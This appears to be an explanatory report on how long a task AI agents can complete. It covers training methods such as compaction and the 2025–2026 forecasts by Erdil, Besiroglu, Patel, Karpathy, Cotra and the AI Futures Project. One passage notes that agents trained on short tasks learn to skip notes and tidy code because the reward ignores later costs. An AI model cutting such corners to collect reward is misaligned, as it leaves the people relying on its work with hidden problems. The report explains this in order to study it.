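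The two lengths in the last row are closer than they look, since an agent might do an expert's eight hours of work in much less time. Hu and colleagues also trained a stronger model, and its success rates on the same two tests rose from 29% to 37% and from 20% to 27%. The share of tasks it solved at least once in five tries hardly changed, so the training had mainly made it more reliable on tasks it could already do.

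Training on short tasks can also teach bad habits. An agent trained only on one-hour jobs has no reason to leave notes or tidy its code, because skipping that work causes problems only later. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a general version of this problem for models that learn from recorded attempts. If a decision's consequences fall outside the shortened stretch used for training, even unlimited data may not reveal which choice was better.

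OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that long internal runs revealed failures that shorter tests had missed.

### Training through compaction

An agent on a long job also needs practice at continuing from a summary of its history. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these summaries matter by keeping the same agent and changing only the model that wrote them. The agent's success rate on software repairs ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%.

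They then included compaction in the training, having the agent write its own summaries and keep its last two turns in full. The final reward applies to the summaries as well as the actions, so the model learns to keep the information that helps it finish the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't reliably teach this. It raised a smaller model's success rate from 47.3% to 52.5% within a single context window, but lowered it from 50.5% to 48.2% when the model used compaction.

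A model trained with an 80,000-token window and up to three compactions had a success rate of 66.4%, compared with 64.0% for a model that trained and worked with a 160,000-token window and no compaction. This comparison slightly favours compaction, because four 80,000-token windows hold twice as many tokens in total. But when both models used compaction while working, the lead of the model trained with it grew from 2.4 to 3.6 percentage points.

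The coding company Cursor trains its Composer model in a similar way. Cassano and Rush report in *Training Composer for longer horizons* that the model's summaries average about 1,000 tokens, while those produced with a carefully written prompt average more than 5,000. They also report that Composer's summaries halve the errors that compaction causes. These figures come from Cursor's own tests. An early version of the model worked for 170 turns to get the video game Doom running on an unusual simulated processor.

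Credit is also hard to assign to summaries, because an agent can fail after writing a good one or succeed after writing a bad one. *RECAP* (2026) therefore adds a separate training signal that evaluates each summary directly. *SuffiCE* (2026) describes methods that train a model to act and summarise together as promising but immature, with a difficult start and poor transfer to new tasks. These methods also don't reduce the time a long task takes, since an agent that summarises well still has to work through the whole job.

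### Work without a quick answer

Nearly all of these remedies suit programming. Tests can score an attempt within minutes, the harness can restore the same starting point for another 24 tries, and a developer can create new tasks by breaking working software.

Choosing a research direction has none of these advantages. Epoch AI notes that it can take months to form a hypothesis, then design and run the experiments, before there is any sign of whether the strategy was good. If one attempt takes three months, the model can be updated only four times a year. Hu and colleagues used 192 attempts for each update (24 at each of eight tasks), which would take 48 years of agent work at three months per attempt.

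Some work can't be repeated. A developer can't launch the same business 24 times to the same customers, or negotiate the same contract again with people who don't remember the last attempt. A simulation can supply the repeats, but the model then learns what works on simulated customers rather than real ones. A learned grader can score a business plan before anyone carries it out, but training then rewards plans that get high scores, which may not be the ones that succeed.

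This would help explain why the models METR tested did so much worse on tasks that require judgment than on work a program can check. Developers may be relying on judgment learned on shorter tasks to carry over to longer ones, but the transfer experiments in the table hardly test that, because they cover programming, data processing and mathematics problems that already had an answer or a marking scheme.

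## Which missing abilities did forecasters name, and how have the forecasts fared?

Several forecasters argued in 2025 that agents lacked abilities such as staying coherent over long tasks or learning on the job, and that these could take years or decades to develop. The length of tasks agents can complete has since grown faster than many of these forecasters expected. But agents still fall short of the standard for an employee, and the published evidence for lasting learning comes from small models.

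### One new ability every three years

In April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil told Patel when they expected AI to be able to do every remote job. Erdil's estimate was about 2045, and Besiroglu's was roughly five years earlier. Both had worked on forecasts at Epoch AI and had just founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work.

Besiroglu supported this by counting about three broad abilities that AI had gained over the previous ten years: playing complex games, using language, and the abstract reasoning needed for mathematics and code. In that time, developers had increased the computation used for training by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so each ability had taken about three years and three orders of magnitude. Besiroglu named three more abilities that might be needed: coherence over very long horizons, agency, and full multimodal understanding (using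 images and sound as well as a person can).

By that count, three more abilities would take nine years and nine orders of magnitude more computation. But Besiroglu thought computation could grow by only three or four orders of magnitude, enough for one ability, before chips, power plants and data centres took up a sizeable share of the world's output. If computation grows fourfold a year, a thousandfold increase takes five years, so growth would slow around 2030 with two abilities still missing.

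Three examples are very few for estimating a rate, and two abilities could arrive together. In another conversation from about the same time, Erdil and Barnett, then colleagues at Epoch AI, discussed why their forecasts differed by a factor of two or three. Erdil raised a doubt that suggests slower progress instead, saying that people in 2010 could also have claimed that only one or two things were left to solve. Each advance has drawn attention to further abilities that nobody had thought to list.

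At least two of the three abilities Besiroglu named have since improved together. The time horizons METR measures have grown many times longer, and the leading models use long contexts much better. Multimodal understanding is further behind, since people still correctly answer many more questions about weeks of video than the best agents do. Besiroglu and Erdil said little about video and gave no figure for how much context an agent would need, so it is hard to say exactly when their conditions would be met.

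### Knowing what to do and not doing it

Matthew Barnett, the more optimistic of the two colleagues, thought the main obstacle was that models couldn't stay coherent over time. The models of early 2025 lost track of even the broad outline of a conversation after a few hours, and most jobs depend on knowing what happened earlier. Erdil agreed that fixing this could be worth trillions of dollars a year. But he considered agency a separate problem, because models also made silly mistakes on tasks that required almost no memory.

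One example came from Colin Fraser, who tests the limits of language models. A model has $10 and a set of numbered files, one of which contains a password. Opening a file costs $1, and the model is told that if a file is empty, all lower-numbered files are empty too. The password must therefore be in the last file, but even reasoning models opened files at random until they found it. In another version, the password is worth $3 and is equally likely to be in any of ten files. The models usually played, although finding the password takes five or six tries on average and the best choice is therefore not to play.

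Erdil's other example was Claude playing Pokémon Red, where it got stuck in a cave called Mount Moon for 48 hours. It could probably have given a human player decent advice on getting out, because the internet is full of guides to the game. When a door led somewhere unexpected, models often concluded that the game was broken instead of correcting their own map. A larger context window would not fix this mistake, because the model already had the information it needed.

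Erdil explained the pattern with Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy are often hard for computers. Evolution has had a very long time to refine abilities that nearly everyone shares, such as handling objects or adapting a plan. It has hardly refined the ability to play chess, which may be why people differ so much at it. Improving chess programs from club level to world-champion level took about 100,000 times as much computation, counting better software as well as faster machines. By this reasoning, AI should master advanced mathematics before everyday competence. Erdil called this a tendency with exceptions.

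Barnett accepted nearly all of these examples but asked why developers wouldn't be able to fix them. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, models had gone from slightly better than guessing to better than human experts in about a year. Erdil replied that whenever developers fixed one set of puzzles, people found others that were no harder for a human, so he couldn't use the number of solved puzzles to predict when people would stop finding new ones.

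The forecasters disagreed mainly about how much training on one kind of task improves a model on others. If it helps widely, fixing a few flaws will fix many more, and models can become agents without a breakthrough. Otherwise, developers will have to fix each flaw separately.

Erdil and Barnett agreed more about possible fixes. Erdil thought it more than 80% likely that training on a trillion tokens of models making plans and carrying them out could supply most of the missing abilities, but nobody had such data. Barnett suggested first training a model on recordings of people at work, then using reinforcement learning on its successful attempts. Erdil called this the most promising approach he could see.

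Liu and colleagues trained KLong in nearly this way, using Claude's attempts instead of people's, and the model then worked far longer before stopping. This favours Barnett's view, at least for work that can be scored by a program or a marking scheme. Poor results on METR's judgment tasks suggest that the improvement carries over less well to work without a clear answer.

### An employee who never learns the job

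Patel's main objection to early dates, in a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), was that models don't improve with practice. He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools for podcast jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and he rated the models five out of ten on these short, text-only tasks. A human editor might start no better but would notice what worked and improve over the months, while the model stayed the same.

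He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the notes became. He therefore expected that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped altogether.

Models did learn something within a session. When Patel rejected a draft paragraph and pasted in his own version, the next suggestion was often good, but the model lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. Summaries didn't reliably preserve such lessons. Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement it had worked out with him, because the summary left out the reason for it.

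Andrej Karpathy, an early researcher at OpenAI, made a similar case in October 2025. He told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that people should expect a "decade of agents" rather than a year of them. He already used coding agents daily, but he meant an agent that someone could hire like an employee or intern. Such an agent would need more intelligence, better use of images and computers, and continual learning. He based the ten-year estimate on intuition from about 15 years in the field, during which he had seen many predictions fail.

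Karpathy had just written a small chatbot system of about 8,000 lines, and the agents had been little help. He had deliberately replaced a standard component with his own code, and they kept trying to put the standard one back. In this case, what the models had learned in training overrode the code they were given. Karpathy therefore suggested that models might do better with less stored knowledge.

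Patel used a comparison of storage to explain why models seem to learn so much better within a session. The weights of Llama 3 70B hold about 0.07 bits per token of training data, while its KV cache takes up about 320 kilobytes per token it reads, about 35 million times as much. Karpathy likened the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the context to working memory. However, the ratio compares storage space rather than knowledge, since a cache entry is far larger than the information in its token.

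Karpathy doesn't think a long context is enough, because people don't seem to keep the whole day in working memory. He thinks sleep turns some of the day's experience into lasting changes in the brain, and that language models have no equivalent step.

### Could growing windows and learning in context be enough?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with Patel in a reply below the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. He thinks people at work mostly notice whether something went well and adjust, and that reinforcement learning can do much the same. In his view, AI was worse than people at judging its own work and needed more examples to learn from, but it was improving at both, so the gap may close without a fundamentally new approach.

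Greenblatt added that learning wasn't yet the main limit on most useful work. In software, agents couldn't match an engineer given three hours, which is too short a time for on-the-job learning to matter much. He also thought it plausible that better continual learning would come from building on what models already do within a context. This is close to Epoch AI's case for a context window that holds months of work.

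Patel's experience partly supports them. A model that picks up his style from one corrected paragraph could keep using that style if the correction stayed in its context, and a year of corrections would take little space as text. The saxophone example is a harder case, because what the student learns never gets into the notes.

In December 2025, Patel predicted for the Dwarkesh Podcast that a developer would release something called continual learning in 2026. He thought this would be real progress, but that human-level learning might take another five to ten years. The small-scale results published in 2026 on learning in the weights are so far consistent with that longer timeline.

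### The tests they proposed

Some of these forecasters named tasks that would change their minds or serve as milestones, and a few attached dates.

| Task | Who proposed it | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Book a flight | Erdil | by the end of 2025 |
| Finish a new video game with no guides | Besiroglu | no date |
| Assemble flat-pack furniture | Barnett | no date |
| Do a small business's taxes from start to finish | Patel | even odds by 2028 |
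| Learn any white-collar job as a person does | Patel | even odds by 2032 |

Agents can probably book a flight by now, since those that ran real businesses for Andon Labs handled longer chains of web pages and decisions. That trial doesn't show how often an agent would get the date and the passenger's name right. Erdil considered booking a flight a very simple task and said it is nobody's whole job, since even a travel agent spends only a small part of the day making bookings.

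The video game is a much stricter test. Besiroglu wanted a model to finish a game released after the model's training data ended, so that the data couldn't include a walkthrough. This would combine long context, images, reasoning and agency. Vending-Bench tests some of these abilities, but its agent works through text and tools, and at least one model had prior information about the test. Its results therefore don't show that a model could learn an unfamiliar game from the screen.

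Erdil also told Patel that he couldn't ask Claude to pick up a cup and move it. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* tested this kind of ability by giving general-purpose language models a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. That is considerable progress for models not built to control a body, but failing about two times in five is far too often for a household robot, and a simulation is easier than a real kitchen. Assembling furniture is harder still, because one badly placed screw can spoil later steps.

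Patel proposed the tax job in response to two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, who had expected that by the end of 2026 a user could tell an AI to do their taxes. They expected the AI to search emails and orders, write to people for missing invoices, ask about doubtful expenses and file the return. Patel thought his own company's taxes would take a competent manager a week.

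The best agents in METR's tests can now do a week of well-specified technical work, but doing taxes is messier because records are scattered over many websites and some people don't answer. Epoch AI's tests of everyday office work are closer to doing taxes, and no model in the latest round reached the standard for an employee. With less than a month of 2026 left, Douglas and Bricken's date looks too early, while Patel's could still turn out to be right or too late.

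Whether Karpathy's intern has arrived depends on the definition. OpenAI announced its automated research intern less than a year after the interview, but its agents still fail at more than half of research tasks that take a few hours. Most employers wouldn't keep an intern who failed that often, although the tasks the agents complete are beyond most interns.

Doubts about creativity in mathematics have held up worst. In April 2025, Erdil said he had never seen a reasoning model come up with a mathematical concept that was even slightly interesting. Seventeen months later, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. A proof is not the same as a new concept, but this one is far more than slightly interesting. Erdil had already admitted to underestimating progress in mathematics, having expected gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad to take about twice as long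 as it did. Moravec's paradox implies fast progress in mathematics, so the result is weak evidence about whether agents will soon be good at ordinary work.

### Forecasts with numbers

Forecasts of time horizons are easier to check, and some have been too high and others too low. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) was disappointed that progress had been only moderately fast. He had seen reasonable arguments for a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was a little over two. Horizons had been doubling every 135 days that year, faster than the long-run rate. Claude Opus 4.6 reached eight hours about six months after GPT-5.

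Ajeya Cotra then guessed too low. In January 2026, the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by December. She guessed 24 hours in case the recent speed-up lasted, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. After the February result for Opus 4.6, she raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours.

METR's November figure of about a working week is close to the top of her January range and well below her March guess. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, going from 40 hours to 100 would take nearly five more months. The March guess looks slightly too high, but an error of a factor of two in METR's measurements could change that, and newer models may already do better.

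Cotra also questioned whether time horizons will still mean the same thing as they get longer. Debugging a failing test is a job for one person, because each step depends on the last, but a month-long project can usually be split into parts that several people work on at once. In the extreme case, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could take on software projects of any size, with some agents managing the others. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. If it works even partly, agents could do much longer projects without any one of them having to remember the whole project.

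The AI Futures Project has repeatedly changed the dates it forecasts. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, has AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to about 75%. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines an automated coder as AI that a leading developer would give up its human programmers to keep.

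By August the group trusted time horizons less. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) pointed out that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies and extrapolate from that.

The largest change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. In November, the group also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

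Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They take this to mean that AI alone speeds up progress 1.7 times, which would put the real world five months ahead of the scenario. But METR would not be surprised by any overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. By the same calculation, AI alone could be speeding up progress by about 1.2 to 2.4 times. The forecast moved by more than a year on this one uncertain estimate for one company, so it could easily move back.

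If the forecast is right, the number of missing abilities matters less, because AI systems could do the research needed to develop them. One of the scenario's creators had already argued this in a 2025 reply to Patel, giving even odds of humanlike learning by the end of 2028 rather than Patel's 2032. Besiroglu and Erdil reply that new methods come from experiments, which need computing power that additional AI researchers would not supply.

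The evidence on how much AI progress depends on computation is poor. Kokotajlo asked some AI researchers how much progress they would make with a thirtieth of their computation, and Patel recalled that they expected about a third of their usual progress. Erdil objected that a single researcher with less computation still benefits from everyone else's discoveries. Nobody has tried cutting the whole field's computation to a thirtieth.

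### Will people set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI's abilities. Longer horizons on METR's tasks are no evidence against this view, because a company may take years to change how it works after an agent becomes able to do part of the job. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that a program can check and its performance on open-ended ones.

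Besiroglu and Erdil expect companies to adopt AI faster once it can stand in for a worker. Erdil said companies already know how to take on new people, who are productive after about six months even in a difficult job. Companies now have to rearrange their work around AI, partly because agents can't learn a job as a new colleague would. If Erdil is right, adoption should be much faster once they can. Kapoor and colleagues' argument implies that it would stay slow even then, because someone would still have to decide what to hand over, check the results and take responsibility for them.
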